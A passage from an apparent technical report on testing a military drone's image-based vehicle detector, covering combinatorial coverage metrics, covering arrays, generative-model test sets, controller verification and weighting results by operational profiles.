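A program may work with each setting on its own and fail only when two particular settings are combined. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, cite earlier research that traced most software faults to interactions among two, three or four components. A tester who tries every small combination of settings at least once should therefore find most faults without trying every complete combination. A covering array of strength t is a list of runs that includes every combination of levels for every set of t factors.

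The drone's four factors form six pairs, and each pair has four combinations of levels, for a total of 24 combinations. These five runs contain all 24, whereas the full factorial takes 16 runs.

| Run | Range | Light | Background | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 m | day | open | absent |
| 2 | 500 m | dusk | woodland | present |
| 3 | 1,500 m | day | woodland | present |
| 4 | 1,500 m | dusk | open | present |
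| 5 | 1,500 m | dusk | woodland | absent |

Covering all 32 triples takes eight runs, and the eight-cell half of the matrix from the earlier fractional design does so.

Every factor is at its first level in run 1 and at its second level in three of the other four runs, with a different set of three for each factor. The same rule works with ten runs if each factor is at its second level in a different set of five of the last nine runs. Any two sets of five runs out of nine overlap, so any two factors are at their second level together at least once. Neither set contains the other, so each factor is also at its second level in some run where the other is at its first. There are 126 such sets, so ten runs cover every combination of levels for any two of 126 factors. By comparison, fitting a second-order model for only 100 factors takes at least 5,151 runs. Lanus and Freeman point out in *Combinatorial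 Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (2025) that, in general, the number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of factors.

Suppose a hand-written program in the drone crashes only in run 2. If a single pair of conditions is responsible, it must be short range combined with dusk, woodland or a net, because the run's other three pairs also occur in runs that worked. One or two more runs would identify the pair. This reasoning works only if the program does the same thing every time in the same cell, and the drone's detector does not.

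### Measuring the gaps in a dataset

Testers of conventional software often measure how much of the code their tests have run, and life-critical aviation software has to meet a strict standard for this coverage. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a poster from NIST and Virginia Tech, that code coverage does not suit neural networks, because their behaviour depends on the input. Testers could run every line of a network's code and learn nothing about how it responds to rare inputs.

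Researchers therefore apply the idea of coverage to the data. For images, they usually work with metadata, the recorded descriptions attached to each image, such as time of day or location. The combinatorial coverage of a dataset D is

CCₜ(D) = number of t-way combinations that appear in D / number of t-way combinations that are possible

Suppose the training images for the drone's detector have three recorded factors and fall into four kinds, while the field footage falls into three kinds.

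| Data | Light | Background | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | day | open | absent |
| Training | day | woodland | absent |
| Training | day | woodland | present |
| Training | dusk | open | absent |
| Field | day | woodland | present |
| Field | dusk | woodland | present |
| Field | dusk | woodland | absent |

Three factors with two levels each make 12 possible pairs. The training images contain nine of them, so pairwise coverage is 75%. The missing pairs are dusk with woodland, dusk with a net, and open ground with a net.

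A gap matters less if the drone never meets the missing combination. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed comparing two datasets with each other instead of with every possible combination. Their set difference is

SDCCₜ(F, T) = number of combinations in F that are absent from T / number of combinations in F

The field footage contains seven pairs of conditions, and the training images lack two of them, dusk with woodland and dusk with a net, so the set difference is 2/7, or 29%. The set difference ranges from 0, when the training data contain every combination seen in the field, to 1, when they contain none.

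The measure gives a different result in the other direction, since four of the nine training pairs (44%) are absent from the field footage. A tester would naturally choose the first direction, because it shows which pairs the drone meets in use that were missing from its training data.

### Aircraft in California

Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) provided early evidence in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*. They trained an aircraft-recognition classifier on about 22,000 images from Southern California, and its performance fell significantly on about 10,000 images from Northern California. According to Lanus and Freeman, performance did not fall when the classifier was trained on northern images and tested on southern ones. The share of southern pairs of conditions that also appeared in the northern images was 10% higher than the share of northern pairs that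 appeared in the southern images.

The southern set was twice as large and still transferred worse, so the number of images does not explain the result. But this is only one comparison between two regions, and a useless measure would have correctly predicted which set transferred better half the time. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) summarises the 2021 research as finding that greater coverage leads to a better-performing model, but a single pair of regions is not enough evidence for that general claim.

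Later research on labelled aircraft in satellite images used a better design. The researchers built a test set containing every combination of the metadata factors. They removed each combination in turn from the training data, trained a new model from scratch, and compared its results on test images with and without that combination. They kept the size of the training set and everything else about the training the same.

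The satellite's resolution, the landscape type and the hour of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle from the vertical affected neither. Because the researchers created the gaps themselves, these results are stronger evidence that gaps cause errors than a comparison of two regions would be. Lanus and Freeman's summary does not give the size of the effects.

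This method requires one training run for each combination, or 24 runs for the pairs in the drone's matrix, and more if results vary between runs. A developer could do this for a small model, but an operational test team usually receives a finished model and could at most ask the developer to do the runs.

### Rotated digits

The most detailed published figures are in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022). Cody, Lanus and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright digits from MNIST, a public set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees.

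They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map made with an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They reduced those numbers to two coordinates and divided the resulting square into 25 regions. They called an image uncovered if the training data lacked at least one of its six pairs of factor levels.

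| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated images' pairs absent from training | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
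| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

Accuracy was lower on the uncovered images at every angle, by 12 to 31 percentage points, so the measure helps a tester find difficult cases. It is much less useful for predicting overall accuracy. At both 15 and 75 degrees, 7% of the rotated images' pairs were missing from training, but accuracy was 95% at 15 degrees and 20% at 75 degrees.

The measure that rose steadily as accuracy fell is the share of training combinations missing from the field data, not the share of field combinations missing from the training data. It rises whenever the field data are narrower than the training data, even if that makes the task easier. If the drone in the small example flew only by day over open ground against vehicles without nets, six of the nine training pairs would be absent from the field. The set difference would be 67%, even though the detector finds 95% of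 vehicles in those conditions.

Most errors also occurred on images that the measure classed as covered. At 30 degrees, about 93% of the wrong answers were on covered images, because only 375 of the 10,000 images were uncovered. Whether an image was covered explains between 1% and 6% of the variance in right and wrong answers, depending on the angle, by the same calculation used earlier for ImageNet's factors.

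The correlation disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder's regions. Turning a digit on its side hardly changes its darkness or loops, so the remaining factors did not capture the rotation.

They also trained one network on digits at 15 degrees and another on digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both were 99% accurate at 15 degrees. On 30,000 images of digits at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the first had 1,337 uncovered images and an overall accuracy of 73%, while the second had 232 and 85%. Broader coverage probably contributed to the second network's higher accuracy, but that network also had 12,000 training images to the first one's 9,000. It had trained on 4,000 images at 30 degrees, and the test appears to have included them, since it used all 10,000 images at that angle.

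Coverage was a poor basis for choosing which new images to add. Training the upright-digit network further on uncovered images alone did not improve its accuracy on digits rotated 60 to 90 degrees. Mixing 50 or 100 uncovered images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Choosing images from the same regions of the map as the uncovered ones worked better. In the California research, by contrast, retraining with a few images chosen by set difference gave higher accuracy than using the same number chosen at random.

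### Six sets of measurements

Cody and Freeman (2023) looked for the same link in six public datasets whose records are lists of measurements or categories, such as the chemistry of wines or the size of cells in breast tissue. They trained three kinds of simple classifier on each dataset, split the test records into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and calculated how many of the training data's combinations each group lacked. The two groups differed in every case except a decision tree on the yeast dataset. Cody and Freeman took this as evidence that coverage can be used to predict errors.

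A simpler explanation is that the groups differ in size. A classifier with 92% accuracy on the breast cancer data gets about 105 of its 114 test records right and nine wrong. Nine records cannot contain nearly as many combinations as 105, even if the classifier's errors have nothing to do with coverage. The one exception supports this explanation, because the decision tree was right on 48% of the yeast records, so its two groups were almost equal in size. Cody and Freeman also found that the difference in coverage grew with the classifier's accuracy, as it would if size were the cause. Drawing equal numbers of right and wrong records would test this.

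The study's main purpose was to test whether a change of coordinates makes coverage more useful. The researchers used metric learning, which transforms the data so that records of different classes lie further apart. After the transformation, the gap between the two groups was larger in 10 of 18 comparisons, about the same in five and smaller in three. The three smaller gaps were all on a dataset of rice grains. Each comparison used the best of three transformations, which had been fitted to all the labels, including those of the test records. Both choices favour the method, so the benefit for new data is probably smaller.

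### The 2013 memorandum and the 2024 manual

DOT&E's 2013 memorandum on judging test designs lists combinatorial designs only as a way to search for problem cases. It assigns that search mainly to developers' tests and, among operational tests, to those of business systems. DoD's 2024 manual includes combinatorial testing among the advances that testers should use as a basis for operational testing of AI.

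Gilmore objected that covering arrays have too little power to measure how performance varies, and the objection holds for the drone. With one pass in each of the five runs, the estimated effect of dusk has a standard error of about 38 percentage points. Making 32 passes in each run, for 160 in total, reduces the standard error to 6.7 points, close to the 6.3 points from 160 passes spread over all 16 cells.

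The five cells still cannot separate interactions from main effects. They provide enough information for an average and four main effects, so the analyst has to assume that every interaction is zero. If the true rates are the invented ones, where only light and net matter, she would find these effects:

| Change | True average effect | Effect estimated from the five cells |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m to 1,500 m | 0 points | +13 points |
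| Day to dusk | −25 points | −32 points |
| Open ground to woodland | 0 points | +13 points |
| No net to net | −30 points | −37 points |

She would report that the detector works better at longer range, and more passes over the same five cells would only make her more certain of that conclusion.

Mostly, though, the manual uses combinations to judge whether a test is adequate. Its two example criteria are how similar the test dataset is to the training dataset and the presence or absence of "feature interactions in a dataset compared to the operational environment". Set difference can measure both. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023), a report that the office sponsored, had listed the lack of such criteria among the problems of testing AI. The manual also requires programme managers to give test organisations access to the training data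 and its metadata, which they need to compare the training and test datasets.

The memorandum and the manual are compatible if testers use coverage to find gaps and a designed experiment to measure performance. A test set of 5,000 images can contain every pair of conditions and also have enough independent images in each cell to estimate a detection rate. The team would list the missing combinations, collect images to fill the gaps that matter, and then calculate power as usual. However, the manual describes combinatorial testing as a way to determine operational effectiveness and sets no threshold for coverage, so a team could read it as permission to report the pass rate of a covering array as the system's performance.

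In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) tested an object detector on public photographs, choosing the images so that every pair, triple or quadruple of labels appeared. The detector's accuracy on these images did not match its accuracy on random samples of the same size. They also tested a network that classifies pedestrians by attributes such as age. The developer's figure for its accuracy was about 95.5%. Choosing all combinations of attributes equally often gave a significantly different figure, and choosing them in realistic proportions gave a closer one.

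The mismatch means that the score is not an estimate of accuracy in use, but the images may still be well chosen for finding faults, because a test set full of rare combinations should give a different score. For the drone, the average detection rate is 70% over the five runs of the covering array and 77.5% over all 16 cells, because netted vehicles at dusk make up two of the five runs but only a quarter of the cells.

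Wiesbrock and Großmann also explain why one test per combination is enough for a braking system but not for a neural network. Brake engineers assume that the result is the same at any speed within a chosen range, so a single test at either 3.1 km/h or 4.9 km/h is enough. For a network, testers can assume at most that the probability of failure is the same for all inputs that share a combination of conditions, and a single test reveals very little about a probability.

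### One image is enough to count as covered

Coverage records whether a combination appears in a dataset but ignores how often it appears. In the small metadata example, adding one image of a netted vehicle at a woodland edge at dusk to the training data would reduce the set difference with the field from 29% to zero. This would be true even if the training set held 100,000 other images, in which case one more would hardly change the network. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge this limit and write that measures based on frequency are still preliminary.

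The result also depends on which factors somebody recorded. A tester who counted vehicle types and directions in the MSTAR radar images would find full coverage. If the metadata had included the patch of ground under each type, the tester would have seen immediately that only 10 of the 100 pairs of type and patch were present. Checking coverage can therefore reveal a harmful pairing that a balanced test of the wrong factors misses, provided that someone recorded the right factors.

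Unimportant factors add irrelevant gaps to the count, so adding every available factor is not a solution. Lanus and Freeman warn that leaving out important factors or including unimportant ones can give misleading results. In field data, some factors are also harder to record than others. Cameras record the time and place automatically, but someone has to look at the image to record a camouflage net. If both the detector and the analyst miss a vehicle, its combination of conditions never enters the data.

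### Counting neurons

Another group of methods measures coverage inside the network. A neuron is one of the network's computing units, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. The 2017 paper *DeepXplore* introduced it as an equivalent of counting the lines of code that a test has executed. Later versions measure how strongly neurons respond, or which combinations of neurons in a layer respond together.

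The method assumes that tests which activate more of the network are more likely to reveal errors. Li, Ma and colleagues challenged this in 2019, when they found no correlation, in initial experiments on natural images, between a test set's coverage of neurons and the number of images the network got wrong. They also argued that natural images produce very few of the possible combinations and that most of the rest come from adversarial inputs, so a tester who aims for high coverage will collect images that would not occur naturally. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on such methods and still lists the link between coverage of the network's internals and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

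Cody and colleagues presented their rotated digits as a rebuttal of Li and Ma's paper. The experiment answers part of the criticism, because it avoids impossible combinations by comparing two sets of natural images. It doesn't show that neuron coverage works, because it measured properties of the images rather than anything inside the classifier. Their approach also suits a buyer better, because the government often lacks the rights to a supplier's network but can describe its own images. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) proposed counting combinations of the coordinates an autoencoder learns, which needs neither the classifier's neurons nor a list of named conditions.

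## Generative models as a source of test factors

The second half of an autoencoder turns a short list of numbers back into an image. Testers can choose the numbers themselves to generate new images. If they treat each number as a factor and ranges of its values as levels, they can run a designed experiment on images without first listing conditions such as light and terrain. They also avoid modelling every tank and tree by hand, as a graphics engine would require.

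### From a few numbers to an image

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), one network, the encoder, turns an image x into coordinates z, and another, the decoder, turns z back into an image. The latent space is the set of all possible coordinates. Engineers train the two networks together to maximise

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, between the encoder's distribution of coordinates, q, and a chosen distribution, p, usually a standard normal for each coordinate. β is normally 1, and larger values push the coordinates towards independence. Because of the penalty, a tester can draw coordinates from a standard normal distribution and expect the decoder to produce images like those in the training data.

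A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator, and has no encoder. The generator turns random coordinates into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Engineers train the two against each other until the discriminator can hardly tell real images from generated ones. A conditional GAN also takes a label, such as the distance to the vehicle, so the tester can set that property directly. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of image in its training data.

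Engineers train a diffusion model by adding noise ε to a training image x₀:

xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) ε

As the step t increases, aₜ falls from 1 to almost 0, until only noise remains. A network learns to estimate the noise from xₜ and a caption. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each step, guided by a text prompt.

| Generator | What the tester sets | How to find the coordinates of a real image |
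|---|---|---|
| VAE | A short list of coordinates | Run the encoder |
| GAN | Coordinates, sometimes with labels | Search for the closest generated image |
| Diffusion model | A text prompt and the starting noise | Run the noise-removal steps backwards, which is approximate |

With a diffusion model, the drone's testers could keep their named factors and write one prompt for each of the 16 cells, such as a netted tank at a woodland edge at dusk. A hundred samples of starting noise per prompt would give 1,600 images with some variety in every cell. But an image may lack the net or show a type of tank that doesn't exist, so someone has to check each one. The wording of the prompt also becomes a factor, as it does in tests of language models. The experiments described next used VAEs and GANs, so their error rates may not apply to diffusion models.

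### Building a test set from coordinates

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) combined a VAE with covering arrays from software testing. To apply this method to the drone, the testers would first train a VAE on aerial images of vehicles and drop any coordinates that carry no information. For a public set of handwritten digits, this step left nine coordinates.

The testers then divide each coordinate into levels of equal probability. With four levels, the cuts on a standard normal distribution are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. Dola and colleagues used 20 levels, each with a probability of 5%.

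The next step is to build a covering array of strength three, which includes every combination of levels for any three coordinates. Three coordinates with 20 levels each have 20³ = 8,000 combinations, and each image contains only one of them, so the array needs at least 8,000 images. The array for the digits had 14,658, while a full factorial of all nine coordinates would need 20⁹, or 512 billion. A team that prefers a space-filling design can spread values u evenly between 0 and 1 and convert each one to a coordinate with z = Φ⁻¹(u), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

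The method also lets testers choose how unusual the images should be. The squared distance of an image from the origin of the latent space is

r² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₉²

An image's squared distance from the origin averages 9, so most images are about 3 units away. Images much further out are rare because some of their coordinates are extreme, and those much closer in are rare because all their coordinates are unusually near the average. The software keeps only combinations that can fall within a chosen band of distances, picks a point for each row of the array and decodes it into an image.

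The testers discard images that nobody can recognise, label the rest, run the detector on them and fit a model to the results. Labelling 14,658 images at ten seconds each takes about 41 hours. A second-order model in nine coordinates has 55 coefficients, so this is more than enough data to fit it. If the team only wants the average detection rate over the generator's images, 1,600 random points would give a standard error of one percentage point at an 80% rate and take about four and a half hours to label.

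The array depends on the number of coordinates, the number of levels and the chosen band, but not on the images or the network under test. Reordering its columns gives another valid array, and nine columns have 362,880 possible orders. A team that receives a new detector every month could therefore make a new test set for each version without rebuilding the array.

### Disagreements on ordinary and rare images

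Dola and colleagues avoided labelling by giving each generated image to two networks trained for the same task and counting a fault when their answers differed. For networks that output an angle, the answers had to have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range. The fault rates below are calculated from their counts. "Ordinary" images come from the central 99% of the distribution, and "rare" ones come from a region that holds about one image in 10,000.

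| Images | Highest possible disagreement on real test images | Ordinary generated images | Rare generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.4% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing | 14.2% | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| Digits in natural scenes | 8.3% | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Runway seen from an aircraft | – | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Simulated road | – | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The second column comes from the networks' published accuracy. If two classifiers have error rates e₁ and e₂, their answers can differ on at most a fraction e₁ + e₂ of the images, because they agree whenever both are right. The classifiers differed on ordinary generated images about twice as often as this limit allows on real ones. Some of the excess may come from unusual combinations in the array, and some from images that the decoder rendered badly, such as a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9.

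Results for the rare images are harder to interpret. Only about six of the 60,000 digits in the training set should lie in the region from which the method generated 16,073 images, so the decoder had almost no examples to learn from there. A fault could mean that the classifiers fail on rare digits or that the decoder generates them poorly. Dola and colleagues checked realism only for ordinary images, and expect that images from too far out will stop resembling the training data. For the simulated road, rare images caused no more faults than ordinary ones.

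The evidence that the method is efficient is stronger. In an hour, random sampling drew 1.5 billion points for the digits, but only 158,000 fell in the rare region, and these covered 88% of the three-way combinations. CIT4DNN covered all of the combinations with 16,100 images in 74 seconds. SINVAD, which searches a VAE's latent space for inputs that cause errors, found more faults on ordinary digits, 842 to CIT4DNN's 671, but it ran for five hours. With two arrays, CIT4DNN found 1,339 faults in 50 seconds.

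*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) argues that CIT4DNN may miss a model's weaknesses because it looks for rare inputs instead. Newer methods search for weaknesses more directly. Speth, Jasper and colleagues, in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, use a conditional VAE to find test cases for the object detectors and traffic-sign classifiers of autonomous vehicles. A search is better for finding faults, but, as with adaptive stress testing, the failure rate among its images is not an estimate of performance. A fixed array does not depend on the detector, so testers can use it to compare versions fairly.

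### Measuring coverage in latent space

The encoder lets testers measure how much of the latent space an existing set of images covers. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, first remove images that are unlike the VAE's training data. They encode the rest, assign each coordinate to a level and count the combinations that appear. In their small example, the filter removes one of four test images because it is all black. The other three contain 11 of the 20 levels across five coordinates, so coverage is 55%. Decoding two more latent points adds the missing nine levels.

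To check that coverage measures variety, the researchers used 737,280 synthetic images of squares, ellipses and hearts, built from five known features: shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. They compared adding images with a new feature value to adding about nine times as many images with existing values. The new values raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. Rotation was the exception, probably because a square turned by 90 degrees looks the same.

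They also reported a nearly perfect rank correlation between coverage and the number of errors that a set of images reveals. This result is weaker than it looks because each set contained all the images of the previous one plus more, so neither number could fall. A useless measure would also correlate this well if it grew with the number of images.

Filtering took more than 99% of the running time, or about 2.3 hours for 10,000 small digit images, although another filter was 13 times faster on colour photographs. Because of the filtering, the method can measure coverage only for inputs that follow the distribution of the VAE's training set, as *TEASMA* (2023) notes. DoD's 2024 manual calls for an independent test set that includes examples from outside that distribution, but this measure does not count those examples.

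### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

If most of the netted tanks in a photograph archive stand in woodland, the effects of nets and trees are confounded. Balakrishnan and Xiong (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, argued that tests on collected photographs of faces have the same problem, because they confuse bias in the algorithm with bias in the dataset. They generated faces in which they changed attributes such as gender and skin tone directly, and measured how the algorithm's performance changed. They also sampled the attributes more evenly than photograph collections do.

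For the drone, the testers could generate 400 scenes, each with and without a net. Suppose the detector loses the vehicle in 12% of the scenes when the net appears and gains it in 2%. The net then lowers the detection rate by ten points, with a standard error of

√((0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10²)/400) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points. With 400 separate scenes in each group and detection rates of 85% and 75%, it would be 2.8 points, so pairing gives the precision of more than twice as many scenes.

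This works only if nothing else in the image changes. A generator that learned nets from woodland photographs may add branches along with the net, which brings back the confounding. People can catch some of these changes. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used human annotators to check its synthetic faces before testing systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person.

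### A generator in front of a controller

Mathematical verification tools can prove that a small network's output stays within limits for every input in a region, but the region must be described mathematically. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that steers a taxiing Cessna using images of the runway from a camera on the wing. Each image has only 8 × 16 = 128 grey pixels, but even dividing each pixel's range in two would split the input space into about 10³⁸ cells.

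The researchers trained a conditional GAN that produces runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two latent coordinates for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input, so the combined network turns these numbers into a steering command. Existing tools can check this combined network.

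They divided the possible positions and headings into cells and calculated, for each cell c,

F(c) = max F(c′) over every cell c′ that the aircraft could reach next

with F = 1 for any cell off the runway. Where F is 0, the aircraft can't leave the runway. Where F is 1, the result is inconclusive, because the calculation overestimates where the aircraft could go. For all images the generator can produce, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to its centre within a few seconds. A designed experiment samples points in a cell, whereas this proof covers every point in it.

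The proof does not cover images that the generator cannot produce. Katz and colleagues estimated how many images the generator misses by calculating the distance from each training image to the closest image it can produce. One simplified generator showed signs of mode collapse, so a proof based on it would cover less. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of one runway.

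*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still describes this approach as the state of the art and notes that there is no established way to model the range of real images mathematically. Each drone image also contains 9,600 times as many numbers as a runway image, so the same proof would be much harder for the drone's detector.

### Coordinates that match no condition

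A VAE trained without labels has no reason to give light one coordinate and range another. Suppose z₁ controls light and z₂ controls range. A second decoder could use the coordinates

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normals, so are w₁ and w₂. Both decoders produce the same distribution of images, so a tester can't tell from the images alone which coordinates are the natural ones. In the second decoder, changing w₁ makes the scene darker and the vehicle more distant.

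The number of informative coordinates also varies between VAEs. When Dola and colleagues trained four VAEs on the same small photographs of animals and vehicles, 11, 11, 25 and 63 coordinates carried information. With 20 levels per coordinate, 11 coordinates give 1.3 million three-way combinations and 63 give 318 million. A coverage figure of 80% therefore means little unless the report also identifies the VAE used to measure it.

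Dola and colleagues reply that the coordinates need no human meaning, because together they still capture the variety in the data. That is reasonable for counting variety but less satisfactory for a covering array's guarantee. Suppose light depends on two coordinates and the net on two others. A netted vehicle at dusk may then require particular levels of all four, and an array of strength three might not contain that combination.

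The result is also hard to use. An analyst who finds that the detector fails when the fourth latent coordinate exceeds 1.3 cannot tell a commander when to keep the drone on the ground. She can look at the failing images and describe what they share. She can also ask people to label the images with light, range, background and net, then fit the usual model to those labels. A conditional generator avoids the problem for any factor recorded in its training data, but the testers must then rely on a list of named factors again.

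### Invalid images and wrong labels

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested five generators on three classification tasks. They called an image valid if a person who knows the subject could confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image can be unrealistic, as when an altered photograph of a dog looks fake but is still recognizable as a dog. Automated checks rated 84% of the generated images as valid and agreed with the 220 human assessors 78% of the time.

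The generators included SINVAD, whose developers had concluded in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* that images from a VAE's latent space match human judgement of what is realistic. The two findings are compatible, since most generated images can be good even if a minority are not.

That minority matters most when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of the generated images are unrecognisable, and the detector fails on all of them and on 1% of the rest. Then about two out of three failures come from unrecognisable images. Engineers who retrain the detector on those failures would mostly be teaching it to find vehicles in images where nobody could recognise one.

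Even a valid image may have the wrong label. Generators usually make small changes to a labeled image and keep its label, but Riccio and Tonella found that the label is sometimes no longer correct. Suppose the drone's generator removes the vehicle from 2% of its daylight images and 20% of its dusk images, and the detector finds 90% of the remaining vehicles in both. If nobody corrects the labels, the measured detection rates are 88% by day and 72% at dusk. The test would show a 16-point drop at dusk caused entirely by the generator.

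Automatic filters help, but they introduce their own bias. The checks Riccio and Tonella examined use a VAE trained on the same data as the network under test, and reject images the VAE reconstructs badly. They sometimes rejected simple images that people still recognised but that looked unlike the original dataset. For the drone, such a filter could reject an image of a snow-covered tank, the kind of image the testers most need.

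### Gaps that the generator inherits

A generator reproduces the patterns in its training images, including misleading ones. A generator trained on the MSTAR radar images, where each vehicle type always appears on its own patch of ground, would probably show each vehicle on that same ground. Testing across its whole latent space would therefore not reveal that a classifier relies on the ground. If the training images include no vehicles in snow, the generator is unlikely to produce one from any point in that space.

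The generator may also reproduce only part of what its training images contain. Dola and colleagues measured the share of real test images that had a generated image close by, using another network's features to judge closeness. The share was 90% for the runway, 75% for handwritten digits and 27% for the simulated road. For the road, covering every three-way combination in the latent space would still have produced nothing close to most of the real test images.

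Fixing the coordinates also removes variation that a camera would record. A VAE's decoder always gives the same image for the same point, and details that its coordinates can't express, such as fine mud or a rare paint pattern, never appear. The test therefore leaves out part of the within-cell variation instead of averaging over it. Training a diffusion model on a much larger collection of photographs could narrow these gaps, but the collection may include very few netted vehicles seen from a small drone at dusk.

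### When synthetic images count as evidence

DoD's 2024 manual allows the independent test dataset to contain real data, synthetic data or both, so it permits a wholly synthetic set. The test plan must clearly identify which data are real and which are synthetic. The manual requires accreditation for simulations but does not specify whether an image generator counts as one. It excludes generative AI as a system under test, and as a result it also has no procedure for judging a generator used to produce test data.

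The strictest reading of the manual's independence requirement is the safest, because a generated test set can meet the rule against sharing items with the training data without being independent of it. Every generated image is new, but if the testers train their generator on the developer's images, or use the same generator that the developer used to make training data, both datasets will have the same gaps.

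Before relying on generated images, testers should check that the detector's results on them carry over to real ones. An easy first check is to pass real, labelled images through the generator's encoder and decoder and run the detector on both versions. If the detector finds 85% of the vehicles in the originals and 70% in the reconstructions, the 15-point loss comes from the generator, because the scenes are the same.

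The testers can then compare regions of the latent space. If the detection rate on generated images is 40% in one region and 85% elsewhere, they can check the gap by encoding real footage, sorting it by region and measuring the real rates. At 80% confidence and 80% power, they would need about ten independent vehicles in each group to detect a gap that large, and about 140 in each to detect a gap between 75% and 85%. They should use footage that the generator's developers never had.

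The most direct evidence comes from staging the scenes, as Leclerc and colleagues did with their rendered household objects. The drone's testers could randomly pick some generated images the detector got right and some it got wrong, then recreate them on the range. They need both groups because a detector that fails on almost everything would appear to confirm any list of failures.

Staging may be the only way to get the rarest images. If a region holds one image in 10,000, the team would need about 100,000 independent real images to find ten. The team can stage a scene that someone can describe, such as a tank under camouflage netting at a woodland edge at dusk, but not a combination of coordinates that nobody can describe.

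## Weighting results by expected use

Planners of a designed experiment spread the runs to estimate the effect of each condition, whether common or rare. The resulting detection rates from range flights, simulated passes and staged scenes therefore don't directly measure what share of the enemy's vehicles the drone will find in a war. The drone's 16-cell matrix puts half the passes at dusk because that gives the most precise comparison with daylight. If only one vehicle in ten appears at dusk in the war, a plain average of the results gives dusk five times the weight it should have.

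### Operational profiles and mission profiles

The team can correct for this if it knows how often each condition will occur. Software engineers call such a set of frequencies an operational profile, which Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Musa wanted developers to divide their effort among a program's functions according to use. Musa (1999) listed the jobs of a telephone system with their probabilities, including 0.18 for an answered voice call, 0.17 for an unanswered one and 0.15 for a fax. If testers choose 1,000 test cases at random with these probabilities, about 180 will be answered voice calls, and the failure rate over all 1,000 estimates the failure rate in use.

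The drone's detector has only one function, so its profile has to describe the inputs instead, giving how often each kind of light, terrain and vehicle will occur.

The armed forces write their version into a document called the operational mode summary/mission profile. The Department of Defense's *Reliability, Availability, Maintainability, and Cost Rationale Report Manual* (2009) describes the summary as giving the relative frequency of each mission and the percentage of time the system will spend in each environment, and the mission profile as a timeline of one mission with its tasks, durations and operating conditions. The manual treats both as a basis for design and testing, and recommends putting them in specifications and contracts as appropriate. The Department of Defense's *RAMC Outline 2017* (2017) also tells programmes to report any significant issues they find in the summary or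 profile.

The manual is about reliability, where hours, miles and rounds fired are the natural units. A detection rate needs shares of vehicles, which can be quite different. Suppose the drone spends 10% of its flying time at dusk, but the enemy prefers to move then, so it meets three times as many vehicles per hour as by day. The share of vehicles it meets at dusk is

(0.1 × 3)/(0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 25%

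An analyst who copied the 10% from the mission profile would give dusk less than half the weight it should have.

### One test, three averages

A stratum is a group of cases that an analyst treats together. Suppose the drone's team sorts its results into three strata: vehicles by day without a net, vehicles by day with a net, and vehicles at dusk. In the earlier invented examples, the detection rate by day is 95% without nets and 85% with them, and the rate at dusk is 90% without nets and 40% with them. If 60% of the vehicles at dusk have nets, the rate for the dusk stratum is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%.

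The estimate for the field is the weighted average

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

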